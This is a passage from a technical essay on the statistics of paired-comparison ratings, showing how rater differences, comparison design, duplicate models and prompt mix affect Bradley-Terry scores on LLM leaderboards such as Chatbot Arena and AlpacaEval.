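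That is encouraging but limited support. The researchers had already selected the events for agreement between communities, and they used only five of them in the comparisons. The unit also had to be adjusted differently for the two student groups, which severity cannot explain because it affects only the zero. Andrich treated the different units as characteristics of the groups. They mean that one group separated the same events more sharply than the other, and comparing in pairs does not cancel that difference.

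Andrich treated the independence of scores from the sample of raters as a hypothesis to check in each data set. The check needs groups of raters that differ systematically, since two random samples from one population should agree even if the hypothesis is false.

### What does not cancel

Severity cancels because it takes the same amount off both impressions. Other differences between raters do not behave this way. Suppose a rater sees A first and B second:

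| Rater effect | Logit of preferring A to B | Does it cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, τ | *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> | Yes |
| Discrimination, *a* | *a*(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) | No |
| Position preference, *p* | *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + *p* | Not in a single comparison |
| Interaction, *g* | *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + *g*<sub>A</sub> − *g*<sub>B</sub> | Only if *g*<sub>A</sub> = *g*<sub>B</sub> |

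**Discrimination** (*a*) can differ between raters as it does between test items. A careful rater who makes little random error has a high *a*, and one who clicks at random has an *a* of zero. Andrich excluded this difference by assuming that every rater has the same amount of error. In practice, raters who agree on the order of the objects may still place the objects different distances apart.

Pooling votes from such raters also distorts the distances between items. Suppose A is one logit above B and B is one logit above C. A sharp rater doubles these gaps, and a blunt rater halves them. If each casts half the votes on every pair, A beats B 75.2% of the time and B beats C equally often, which gives 1.11 logits for each step and 2.21 for both. But A beats C only 85.7% of the time, which gives 1.79 logits. The direct gap from A to C is smaller than the two steps combined, although each rater's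 own votes fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

**Position preference** is a tendency to favour whichever object comes first or second. Researchers have measured it in both LLM judges and people. It can arise when a rater's severity changes between the two readings. If a rater becomes stricter after the first essay, they judge the second more harshly, and this difference in severity does not cancel when the two are compared.

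The usual protection against position bias is to show each pair in both orders. If A's true lead over B is 1 logit and raters favour the first position by 0.5, A wins 82% of the votes when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. These percentages correspond to 1.5 and 0.5 logits, which average to the true gap of 1. Pooling the votes averages the percentages instead, giving 72%, or 0.94 logits, which removes most of the bias but slightly understates the gap. Always showing A first would give 1.5 logits. In a later study of five statements, Andrich put each statement first in two of its four comparisons and second in the other two.

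**Interaction** is a rater's effect on particular objects, beyond the rater's effect on all of them. Andrich discusses it only briefly, to distinguish it from severity. R. Darrell Bock had studied choices in which a person especially likes one object, such as a certain food, and this "preference" affects every comparison that includes it. Andrich set interaction aside because he thought people were less likely to have such preferences for the statements in a test, and because researchers could check for them.

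His reason is weaker for chatbots. Some raters prefer answers written as lists, and others prefer paragraphs. If A and B are both lists, a rater's preference for lists improves their impression of both equally, so it cancels out. If only A is a list, the preference still affects which answer they choose. A preference that all raters share becomes part of A's score, and one that varies among them makes the score depend on who votes.

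Whitehouse and Pollitt write that a judge's bias is unimportant as long as judges can perceive differences in quality "based on a set of shared criteria". They add that the model will fail, and establish no scale, if judges disagree about what counts as good. The program that fits the model will still return scores, so the analyst has to check how well those scores predict the votes.

### Two kinds of rater in one pool

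A small example shows what interaction can do when every rater is consistent. Answer A is accurate and clear, answer B is clear but inaccurate, and answer C is neither. Half the raters care only about accuracy, so they put A 4 logits above both B and C. The other half care only about clarity, so they put A and B level, 4 logits above C.

| | Accuracy raters | Clarity raters | All raters together |
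|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 98.2% (4 logits) | 50% (0 logits) | 74.1% (1.05 logits) |
| B beats C | 50% (0 logits) | 98.2% (4 logits) | 74.1% (1.05 logits) |
| A beats C | 98.2% (4 logits) | 98.2% (4 logits) | 98.2% (4.00 logits) |

The votes from each half of the raters fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The steps from A to B and from B to C are 4 and 0 logits for the accuracy raters and 0 and 4 for the clarity raters, so both sets add up to the 4 logits between A and C. The pooled votes do not fit the model, because the two steps of 1.05 logits add up to 2.10, while the direct comparison of A and C gives 4.00.

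The discrepancy arises because pooling averages percentages, while the scale is in logits. The average of 4 logits and 0 logits is 2 logits, which corresponds to a preference of 88%, but the average of 98.2% and 50% is only 74.1%. Even if the accuracy raters always chose A over B, the pooled share would be only 75%, because the clarity raters would still split evenly. The route through B can therefore give at most 2.20 logits, while the direct gap between A and C has no upper limit.

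A fitting program has to settle on one gap. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the results for A and C mirror each other, so B lies exactly halfway between them. Call the distance from A to B *d*, which makes the distance from A to C 2*d*. The best-fitting scores are those for which A's expected share of wins over B and over C adds up to the observed total:

1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>) + 1/(1 + e<sup>−2*d*</sup>) = 0.741 + 0.982 = 1.723

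The solution is *d* = 1.32, so the reported gap between A and C is about 2.64 logits. These scores imply that A should beat B 78.9% of the time and C 93.4% of the time. Both figures are off by almost five percentage points, and more votes in the same proportions will not reduce these errors.

The same two objects are 2.10, 2.64 or 4.00 logits apart, depending on which pairs the raters compared. The mix of raters also changes the distances. If 80% of them care about accuracy, and the answers and each kind of rater stay the same, the gap between A and B rises from 1.05 to 2.05 logits and the gap between B and C falls from 1.05 to 0.39.

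None of these raters is unusually severe, prefers a position or votes carelessly, so a developer could screen them for self-consistency and find nothing wrong. The remedy is to model their differences in taste, as later models in Thurstone's tradition do. Böckenholt (2006) notes in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses* that advances in computing have let choice models include several sources of variation in preference among respondents.

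### Raters with ideal points

Jansen (1984), in *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling*, disputes Andrich's equivalence, arguing that it depends on an implicit assumption about the population of subjects, the people who do the comparing. He calls the assumption rather restrictive, thinks it seldom holds in practice, and finds that it seems to contradict the psychological reasoning Andrich gave for the equivalence. He concludes that Thurstone's model is not a sample-independent counterpart of Rasch's for paired comparisons, and he tentatively proposes another one.

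The third name in his title is that of the American psychologist Clyde Coombs, whose theory suggests what the assumption might be. Coombs supposed that each person has an *ideal point* on the same scale as the objects and prefers whichever object lies nearest to it. Consider three answers of 100, 200 and 400 words. A rater who wants 120 words ranks them short, medium, long. One who wants 350 words ranks them in the reverse order. For any pair, the rater's choice depends on which side of the midpoint the ideal lies:

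| Ideal length | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| Below 150 words | short, medium, long |
| 150 to 250 words | medium, short, long |
| 250 to 300 words | medium, long, short |
| Above 300 words | long, medium, short |

In this theory, no rater puts the medium answer last. Each rater ranks the answers by their distance from the rater's ideal point, as if the common scale were folded there. Coombs called recovering the common scale from these folded rankings *unfolding*.

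An ideal point looks like severity, since both place the rater on the same scale as the objects, but it does not cancel. Andrich developed a probabilistic version of Coombs's theory in *Hyperbolic Cosine Latent Trait Models for Unfolding Direct Responses and Pairwise Preferences* (1995). He supposed that a rater silently accepts or rejects each object and is more likely to accept one that is close to the ideal. If the rater would accept exactly one of the two, that one is the choice. When the range of acceptance is equally wide for all objects, the logit of preferring A to B for a rater with ideal point *y* is

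ln cosh(*y* − *s*<sub>B</sub>) − ln cosh(*y* − *s*<sub>A</sub>)

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh *x* = (e<sup>*x*</sup> + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)/2, grows at the same rate on both sides of zero, so only the distance from the ideal matters. With A at 1 and B at 0, the preference changes with the rater as follows:

| Rater's ideal point | Logit of preferring A | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 73% |
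| 2 | 0.89 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | −0.43 | 39% |
| −5 | −1.00 | 27% |

For a rater far above both objects, the logit is the difference between the objects' scores, as in Bradley-Terry. For a rater far below both, the sign is reversed. Andrich proved that his model approaches Bradley-Terry as the rater moves away from the objects, and noted that nobody can tell the two processes apart from the data if all raters lie far to one side of all the objects. Bradley-Terry can therefore fit well even if the raters only stated what they liked.

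Jansen probably had this assumption in mind, although the link is an inference. People usually want as much accuracy as they can get, so their ideal lies beyond every answer and Bradley-Terry is reasonable. For length, humour or political opinion, ideals fall among the objects, so the assumption is restrictive. This reading would also explain the contradiction he saw. When Andrich removed severity by conditioning, the informative people were those who placed themselves between the two objects and so accepted only one. There are no such people if everyone stands to one side of all the objects.

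Jansen had already tried to combine Coombs's unfolding theory with the Rasch model. Dijkstra, van der Eijk and colleagues (1980), in *A Discussion on Stochastic Unfolding*, describe his master's thesis from the previous year, which applied the Rasch model to the midpoints between objects. Each midpoint served as a test item, and a person's choice between the two objects depended on the distance between the person and the midpoint.

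A rater who wants 50-word answers is 100 words from the midpoint between short and medium, 200 from that between short and long, and 250 from that between medium and long. The rater should therefore prefer medium to long more reliably than short to long, even though the short answer is closest to the ideal. In general, when three objects lie on the same side of a person, the preference between the nearest and the farthest should fall between the other two preferences in strength. But the Bradley-Terry model requires it to be at least as strong as the stronger of those two, a property known as *strong stochastic transitivity*.

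Dijkstra and colleagues tested this on a Dutch survey in which people compared six political parties in pairs. They grouped respondents by the party they intended to vote for, so that members of each group would have similar ideal points. This let them examine, for example, how Labour voters compared three parties that all stood to Labour's right. Every such set of three showed strong stochastic transitivity, which counts against the midpoint models for these data. Communist voters and supporters of the Calvinist SGP, at the two ends of the scale, also ordered the parties in ways that a single left-to-right line could not explain.

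The survey is evidence against Jansen's early model but not against his objection to Andrich. Strong stochastic transitivity is also too weak a condition to show that a single set of scores fits everyone. The pooled votes on accuracy and clarity easily satisfy it, since 98.2% is more than 74.1%, but they still differ from the Bradley-Terry prediction by 1.9 logits.

### Judging an attribute and stating a preference

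Andrich tried his 1995 model on statements about capital punishment, including "I think capital punishment is necessary but I wish it were not". A researcher can ask people which of two such statements is more favourable to capital punishment. Opponents and supporters who understand the statements should give the same answer, as Thurstone expected pacifists and militarists to do. If the researcher instead asks which statement is closer to their own view, opponents and supporters should often disagree.

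Andrich used the second kind of question. His 41 respondents, from a class at Murdoch University in Australia, compared five statements in all ten pairs. Because his model had a parameter for each respondent, he could recover a common scale from their conflicting choices. A plain Bradley-Terry analysis could not have separated the statements from the opinions of the class. The statements' positions correlated at 0.98 with those from an earlier exercise where the same people agreed or disagreed with each statement, and the respondents' own positions correlated at 0.84. However, the sample was small, and he had set aside four other people whose answers clashed badly with the expected order.

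Manichev, Fedorov and Bykov (2018), in *The Relationship Between the Thurstonian Law of Comparative Judgment and Other Models*, write that Thurstone's model is meant for raters who compare objects on a named attribute and disregard their own ideal, while Coombs's is meant for raters who choose what they like. A table in William Revelle's chapter *A Theory of Data* shows Thurstone's scaling as a comparison between two objects that results in an order, and preferential choice as a comparison between the person's distances from two objects. Both distances are measured from the person's position, so subtracting one from the other does not remove the effect of that position.

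Whitehouse and Pollitt gave their judges two official statements of what matters in geography and asked which essay showed more evidence of development in those respects. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the better answer without any such statement, so they have to decide for themselves what "better" means. One visitor may be judging accuracy and another may be looking for a friendly tone, and the votes don't record which criterion each used. People who compare responses to train reward models also disagree in this way.

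Manichev and colleagues suggest informally that comparing two objects may narrow the question, because seeing them side by side draws attention to an attribute they share. That could make a single verdict clearer. But if one pair draws attention to accuracy and another to clarity, the distances measure different attributes, and their sum has no clear meaning.

Naming an attribute does not guarantee that raters will use it. Someone told to judge accuracy may still favour a familiar style, and two people may understand "accurate" differently. But the instruction makes Andrich's cancellation plausible, because raters who follow it should leave out the personal preferences that would otherwise stay in the difference.

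Preference votes are the right data for some purposes. A company that wants to know which of two assistants its customers would choose needs a score that depends on those customers. Andrich similarly allowed, for scales in general, that when two samples give different relative values, the difference describes the samples and can be as informative as agreement. But the company can't assume that another group of customers would put the same distance between the two assistants.

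## Whether a score depends on what else was compared

On a large leaderboard, many pairs of models are rarely or never compared directly, so the score gap between two models depends largely on votes on other pairs. If A and B have both been compared with C, the Bradley-Terry model uses those two results to estimate the gap between A and B. The opponents are agents in Rasch's sense, so specific objectivity requires the gap to be the same whichever opponent is used.

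Linacre (1989), in *Rank Ordering and Rasch Measurement*, derives the pairwise formula from this kind of requirement. He considers judges who each rank some of the examinees, and requires every ranking to work as though it did not depend on the judge or on the tasks the judge had in mind. He notes that the result has the form of the Bradley-Terry model, but he regards that model as a way to describe data, and his aim is measurement. If the data fit the model, which is a strict condition, it generally makes no difference how many examinees each judge ranks or how many judges rank each examinee, as long as the rankings overlap.

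### The cycle condition

Write *L*<sub>AB</sub> for the logit of preferring A to B. In the Bradley-Terry model it equals *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>. Going round three objects and back to the start gives

*L*<sub>AB</sub> + *L*<sub>BC</sub> + *L*<sub>CA</sub> = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) + (*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>C</sub>) + (*s*<sub>C</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>) = 0

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same holds for a loop of any length. Since *L*<sub>CA</sub> is −*L*<sub>AC</sub>, this is Good's rule for multiplying odds, written in logits.

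Conversely, suppose the logits around every three objects sum to zero. We can pick any object R as a reference, give it a score of 0, and let every other object's score be its logit against R. For any A and B, the condition then gives *L*<sub>AB</sub> = *L*<sub>AR</sub> + *L*<sub>RB</sub> = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Rasch used a reference item in the same way in his 1968 proof.

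The condition is harder to meet with more objects. A set of *n* objects has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 logits but only *n* − 1 free scores, which leaves (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 independent conditions. That is one condition for three objects, 10 for the six universities in Cattelan's survey, and 1,176 for 50 language models.

Individual votes can form a cycle without breaking the rule. Hamilton and colleagues give an equivalent version, the *product rule*, which requires the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" to be exactly as probable as the cycle in the opposite direction. Under the model, if A is one logit above B and B is one logit above C, three independent votes, one on each pair, produce each of these cycles 6.4% of the time.

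### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's axiom concerns other objects that are available at the moment of choice. Let *T* be a full menu and *S* a smaller menu taken from it. The axiom states that

P(A chosen from *S*) = P(A chosen from *T*) / P(any member of *S* chosen from *T*)

Suppose people who see three answers choose A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If C is unavailable, under the axiom they choose A 50/80 of the time, or 62.5%. The odds of A over B are 5 to 3 with or without C. The odds of B over C are 3 to 2, and the odds of C over A are 2 to 5. These three odds multiply to 1, so the axiom implies the cycle condition.

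The cycle condition doesn't imply the axiom. Suppose people like A and B equally, and B′ is an exact copy of B. Every pair then splits evenly, so every logit is zero and the cycle condition holds. Under the axiom, people offered all three would choose each a third of the time. But people who first decide which kind of answer they want, and then pick a copy, will choose A half the time. Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce expected complex choices made in several stages to depend on how people group the options.

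Voters on Chatbot Arena see only two answers at a time, so a third model cannot distract them in this way. It can affect the gap between A's and B's scores only through votes on other pairs.

### Transitive but not additive

A common check for inconsistency is to look for three objects of which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. If there are none, the preferences are *transitive*. The Bradley-Terry model requires much more. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time:

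| Condition | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 70% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 80% |
| Bradley-Terry | 90.3% exactly |

When A usually beats B and B usually beats C, each of the three kinds of transitivity sets a minimum for how often A beats C, whereas the cycle condition sets the exact rate. Strongly transitive data can therefore fail the cycle condition, as the pooled votes on accuracy and clarity did.

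Scores can come out in the wrong order even when the data are transitive. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) examines three players. Player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, and player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent and player 2 wins 95% against player 3. If every pair plays 100 games, player 1 wins 110 in total and player 2 wins 140. Bradley-Terry scores follow total wins when every pair has met equally often, so player 2 scores 0.44 logits above player 1, even though player 1 is the better player.

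This reversal can happen only if strong transitivity fails. Under strong transitivity, player 1 would beat player 3 at least 95% of the time. A better object would also do at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, so with equal numbers of comparisons it would have at least as many wins, and the order would be right. The distances between scores may still be wrong. Bertrand and colleagues cite a proof by Nihar Shah and Martin Wainwright that models with one number per object approximate some strongly transitive data poorly.

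Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a strength *u* and a consistency *v*, and setting the logit of A beating B to *v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub>(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>). When every *v* is positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, but the unit changes from pair to pair, much as it does between flat and steep test items. They fitted the model to over 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy game. Among chess players who had met more than 80 times, every *v* was positive, so the fitted results were fully transitive. StarCraft was less transitive than chess, even among players who had met more than 200 times. Players who meet that often are a select group, so the finding may not extend to pairs of very unequal strength.

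### When scores share a scale

The model can link two objects only through a chain of comparisons. Suppose raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding 5 to the scores of C and D doesn't change the model's predictions for the comparisons the raters made, so the gap between the two pairs is arbitrary.

A chain of comparisons linking two groups is still not enough to fix the gap between their scores if the results between the groups all go one way. If the only such result is B's win over C, the fit keeps improving as B's group moves further above C's, so no finite gap is best. Lester Ford stated the exact requirement in 1957: for every way of dividing the objects into two groups, each group must contain an object that has beaten one in the other. A single object that has won all its comparisons violates this requirement, and its score is infinite. Cattelan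 describes remedies that keep the score finite by adding a penalty to the fit, but the size of the gap then depends partly on the penalty.

Meeting Ford's requirement guarantees finite scores, but they may be very imprecise. The standard error of a logit from *w* wins and *l* losses is roughly √(1/*w* + 1/*l*). If the only votes linking the two groups are between B and C, and those votes are evenly split, the error in the link is 0.2 logits with 100 votes and about 1.4 logits with two. This error affects every comparison between the groups, even if each group has thousands of votes of its own.

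*The Leaderboard Illusion* raises this problem for Chatbot Arena. By its count, 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. A model that has stopped appearing never meets later arrivals, so its place relative to them depends on models that met both. The paper simulates 2,000 battles among seven models with known strengths. The scores gave the right order when all pairs could meet, but put four of the seven models in the wrong places when only some pairs could. The simulated battles followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so these errors come from chance and from weak or missing links between models, not from a poor fit to the Bradley-Terry model. The paper warns that removals could split the real Arena into separate groups, but it does not report that this has happened.

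### Why the comparison design matters

The *comparison design* is the list of pairs that raters compared and how often they compared each one. Its effect on the scores follows from the equations that a fitting program solves. Let *n*<sub>AB</sub> be the number of comparisons between A and B, and *p*<sub>AB</sub> the share that A won. The most probable scores satisfy, for each object A,

Σ *n*<sub>AB</sub> [ *p*<sub>AB</sub> − 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>) ] = 0

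where the sum runs over all A's opponents B. The bracket is the error in one pair, the observed share minus the predicted share. The equation therefore requires A's total wins to match the predicted total.

If the cycle condition holds, one set of scores makes every bracket zero, apart from chance variation. The counts *n* then multiply zeros, so the design affects only the precision of the scores. If the condition fails, no set of scores makes every bracket zero, and the program has to balance positive errors against negative ones, weighted by the counts. The more votes a pair has, the more closely the scores fit its result.

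Take three objects where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Each of these results is 0.85 logits, so they sum to 2.54 instead of 0. Suppose each of the first two pairs has 100 votes and the number of votes on C and A varies:

| Votes on C and A | Reported gap, A above C | Implied share for A against C (true share 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 logits | 84% |
| 10 | 1.26 logits | 78% |
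| 50 | 0.40 logits | 60% |
| 100 | 0 logits | 50% |
| 200 | −0.32 logits | 42% |

If each pair is compared equally often, each object wins half its comparisons and all three tie. If C and A are never compared, the program adds A's lead over B to B's lead over C and puts A 1.69 logits above C, although C usually beats A. The tied scores are no more correct than the others, since they imply an even split for three pairs that all split 70 to 30.

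The tie also shows how scores can hide a cycle. Hamilton and colleagues point out that if three votes form a cycle, reversing all three leaves every object's total wins unchanged. The scores depend only on these totals and the design, so a strong cycle and its reverse can produce the same scores as votes that split evenly.

With three objects, the reported gap always lies between the direct result and the sum of the two indirect steps. Here the direct result is −0.85 logits and the indirect sum is 1.69. The difference, 2.54 logits, is the amount by which the comparisons fail to sum to zero around the cycle, and it is the most that any design can move a gap. A small failure of the cycle condition can therefore change the gap only slightly.

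### One baseline for every model

Some automatic benchmarks use an extreme design in which every model meets the same opponent. In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares each model's answers to a set of varied instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the benchmark ranks models by their win rates against that baseline. If the cycle condition holds, any baseline gives the same order. But in the 70% cycle, baseline A gives the order C, A, B; baseline B gives A, B, C; and baseline C gives B, C, A.

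Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ranked 20 models released up to 2024, using each model in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, saw each pair of answers in both orders. Only four models held the same place in all 20 rankings, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61% of places on average. Some of this variation would occur even with a perfectly consistent judge, because a small sampling error can swap two neighbouring models.

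When GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from three models in pairs, its preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions if the models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% if all three were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older judge, the rate was between 21% and 23% whichever models were compared. Choosing at random for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely telling these answers apart.

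After averaging over the instructions, no three models formed a cycle in their overall win rates any longer, but the cycle condition still failed. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models compared, split evenly with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. In logits, the direct gap is 0.94 and the gap through GPT-4o is 0.75. Averaging can create such a discrepancy even if the preferences on each instruction fit the model, as pooling two kinds of rater did in the example of accuracy and clarity.

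Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. They also tested choosing opponents whose scores are close to the model's current score. This cut the number of opponents for a new model on a list of 20 from 19 to five, and agreed with the Arena almost as well as the full tournament. Comparing all pairs equally often keeps the design constant, so the choice of baseline can't change the order. But it doesn't make the preferences additive, and the scores are still averages over this particular set of opponents.

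### Uneven sampling on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has never compared all pairs equally often. Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on models of similar strength, because those are the hardest to tell apart. They also designed a rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. *The Leaderboard Illusion* collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and calculated the share of each day's battles that included each model. The highest daily share was 34% for models from Google and OpenAI, compared with 3.3% for models from Reka, a smaller company. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, whose models the Arena ranks.

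If the Bradley-Terry model is right, sampling some models more often makes their scores more precise but does not favour them. If Bradley-Terry is wrong, the scores also depend on how often each pair was compared. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) also argue that, on ranking platforms in general, an unadjusted fit can give different scores and rankings under different sampling policies, even with unlimited votes and unchanged preferences.

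The remedy is to decide which design the scores should represent and weight the votes to match. Chiang and colleagues choose a design in which all pairs are equally common. They divide each vote by the probability that the site would show that pair, so a vote on a rare pair counts for more. In the 70% cycle with ten votes on C and A, each of these votes would count ten times, and the three objects would tie, as they do with equal counts. Sargent and colleagues aim for the same design and extend the method to sampling rules that change as votes come in.

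Weighting cannot help with a pair that the site never shows, and it makes the scores less certain when a few votes carry heavy weights. Sargent and colleagues use an LLM judge's predictions to recover some precision, but they prove that the site must keep showing pairs at random unless the judge predicts human votes perfectly. They report that the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29 on the Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026.

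Small departures from the cycle condition matter when scores are this close together. The Arena reports scores in Elo points, about 174 to the logit, so the discrepancy of 0.19 logits that Xu and colleagues found is about 33 points. In March 2025, Cohere entered two identical copies of one model under different names for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference well within their margins of error, yet four other models ranked between them. An effect of 33 points could therefore move a model past several others.

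Weighting by pairs also fails to correct for when people voted. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates four models and two kinds of task, with 1,000 battles mostly on the first kind and then 1,000 mostly on the second. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. If D drops out after the first phase, A and D finish lower in the ranking, and B and C higher, than if D stays. Giving D's votes extra weight would not fix this, because nearly all of them concern the first kind of task. The chosen win rates reverse sharply between tasks, so the simulation shows how the effect arises but not how large it is on the real site, where it depends on how much the mix of prompts shifts.

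### Duplicate opponents

Even when all pairs get equal weight, the scores depend on which models are on the list. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of C to the 70% cycle, and raters compare all pairs equally often. Raters split evenly between the two copies. B now usually beats two of its opponents, and A usually loses to two. B, which had been tied with A, now scores 0.40 logits higher, although A still beats B 70% of the time. As more copies of C are added, the gap approaches 1.69 logits, the value it would have if raters had never compared A and B.

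*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes adding copies of an agent as a way to manipulate Elo ratings, and shows that the ratings' prediction error can rise quickly as copies are added. The copies don't have to be exact, as long as they perform similarly. Developers often test many similar versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. If votes from comparisons with such variants count toward the scores, a model that happens to do well against them will score higher the more of them there are. If the cycle condition holds, copies have no effect, because the gap between two models is the same whichever opponent they are compared through.

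David Balduzzi and three colleagues proposed a rating that duplicates don't change in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). Their method, *Nash averaging*, uses a game in which two players each pick a model, and the first player's payoff is the logit of the probability that their model beats the other. At the game's equilibrium, each player picks at random from a mix of models that no single model beats on average. A model's rating is its average logit against opponents drawn from this mix, and if several mixes qualify, the method uses the most even one. In the 70% cycle, the mix gives each model a third, and all three get a rating of 0. Adding a copy of C splits C's third between the two copies, and every rating stays at 0.

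The same paper extended Elo with additional numbers for each player that represent cycles. Bertrand and colleagues later compared their own method with this extension by hiding a fifth of the results in a range of games and predicting them. Their method was more accurate on average and used fewer numbers. They also mixed an additive game with a cyclic one, three to one. Elo's typical error in predicting the hidden win rates was 10 percentage points. Using two numbers per player reduced the error only slightly, but using four reduced it to under 3 points. These methods give up a single score per player to predict better, and some reward models make the same trade-off.

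Other successors kept the idea of an equilibrium. Czarnecki and colleagues used it in 2020 to sort players into levels of strength. Equilibria are hard to compute when more than two players meet at once, so a method called α-rank uses a different kind of solution. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* instead uses voting theory, a field with a long history of research on how similar candidates affect an election.

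Nash averaging removes the effect of copies, but its ratings still depend on which other models are in the list. Removing A from the 70% cycle leaves only B and C, and the equilibrium then consists entirely of B because B usually beats C. B's rating stays at 0, but C's falls from 0 to −0.85, even though raters still prefer B to C 70% of the time.

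## Whether a leaderboard score depends on the prompts

When two models answer the same prompt, its difficulty is the same for both and cancels from their comparison, as a rater's severity does, but the prompt's discrimination and its interaction with particular models remain in it.

If prompt *p* has discrimination *a* and gives each model its own advantage *g*, the logit of preferring A is

*a*<sub>p</sub>(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) + *g*<sub>Ap</sub> − *g*<sub>Bp</sub>

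A request for the capital of France has a discrimination near zero, because every model gives much the same answer. Suppose A leads B by 2 logits on demanding prompts and they split the votes evenly on trivial ones. If a tenth of the prompts are trivial, the pooled gap is 1.68 logits, and if half are trivial, it is 0.80. Discrimination changes the size of the gap but leaves A ahead. Prompts that are far too hard for both models can also narrow the gap, since voters have little reason to prefer one useless answer to another.

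Interaction can reverse the order. Suppose, as in the earlier example of programming requests and poems, that A leads B by 1 logit on coding prompts and trails by 1 logit on writing prompts:

| Share of coding prompts | A's share of all votes | Pooled gap in logits | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73.1% | +1.00 | +174 |
| 70% | 59.2% | +0.37 | +65 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 40.8% | −0.37 | −65 |
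| 0% | 26.9% | −1.00 | −174 |

Model A ranks above model B when 70% of the prompts are about coding, but below it when only 30% are. A rank therefore describes how models compare on a particular mix of prompts.

### How Arena computes its scores

LMArena, as Arena was then called, published the code behind its leaderboards as a package named Arena-Rank. It fits a Bradley-Terry model that can include extra terms for the circumstances of a vote, and LMArena uses these terms for *style control*, an adjustment for how answers are presented. *Style* here means features such as length and formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, applies the same method and describes the model. It adds the difference between the two answers on each feature *x*:

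logit of preferring A = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + β₁(*x*<sub>1A</sub> − *x*<sub>1B</sub>) + β₂(*x*<sub>2A</sub> − *x*<sub>2B</sub>) + …

The fitting program estimates the coefficients β together with the scores. Suppose A and B are equally good, but voters favour the longer answer by 0.5 logits and A's answer is longer in 80% of their battles. A then wins 57% of the votes, and a plain fit puts it about 51 points ahead. A fit with style control attributes that lead to length and gives a gap of zero.

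This adjustment assumes that each coefficient is the same for all the prompts on a board. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it returned the search board to plain Bradley-Terry scores while it studied the difference. The effect of style can depend on the prompts too, so a coefficient estimated on one kind of prompt may correct too much or too little on another.

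*Category boards* deal with prompt content by ranking models on votes from one kind of request. In November 2025 Arena introduced eight boards for occupational fields such as law and medicine, and an Expert board for the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. It reports that Expert prompts separate models more sharply, meaning they have higher discrimination, so a 50-point lead on the Expert board may correspond to a smaller lead on the overall board.

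Category leaderboards narrow the mix of prompts, but the mix can still change. In October 2025 Arena removed prompts from its Coding category that merely looked like code, and applied the new rule to old votes too. It made a larger change in May 2026, when it began counting votes from battles between two random models that it had been inserting into 10% of its ordinary one-model chats. These battles include the earlier conversation, and their prompts are longer, harder and more often about coding.

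Arena found that voters in the new data favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. It added a term to its statistical model for each bias. These terms correct for how Arena collected the votes, but the announcement describes no correction for the changed mix of prompts. Arena did warn that scores might shift slightly. It also states that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased however often it samples each model, but this only adjusts for which models are compared, and visitors still choose the prompts.

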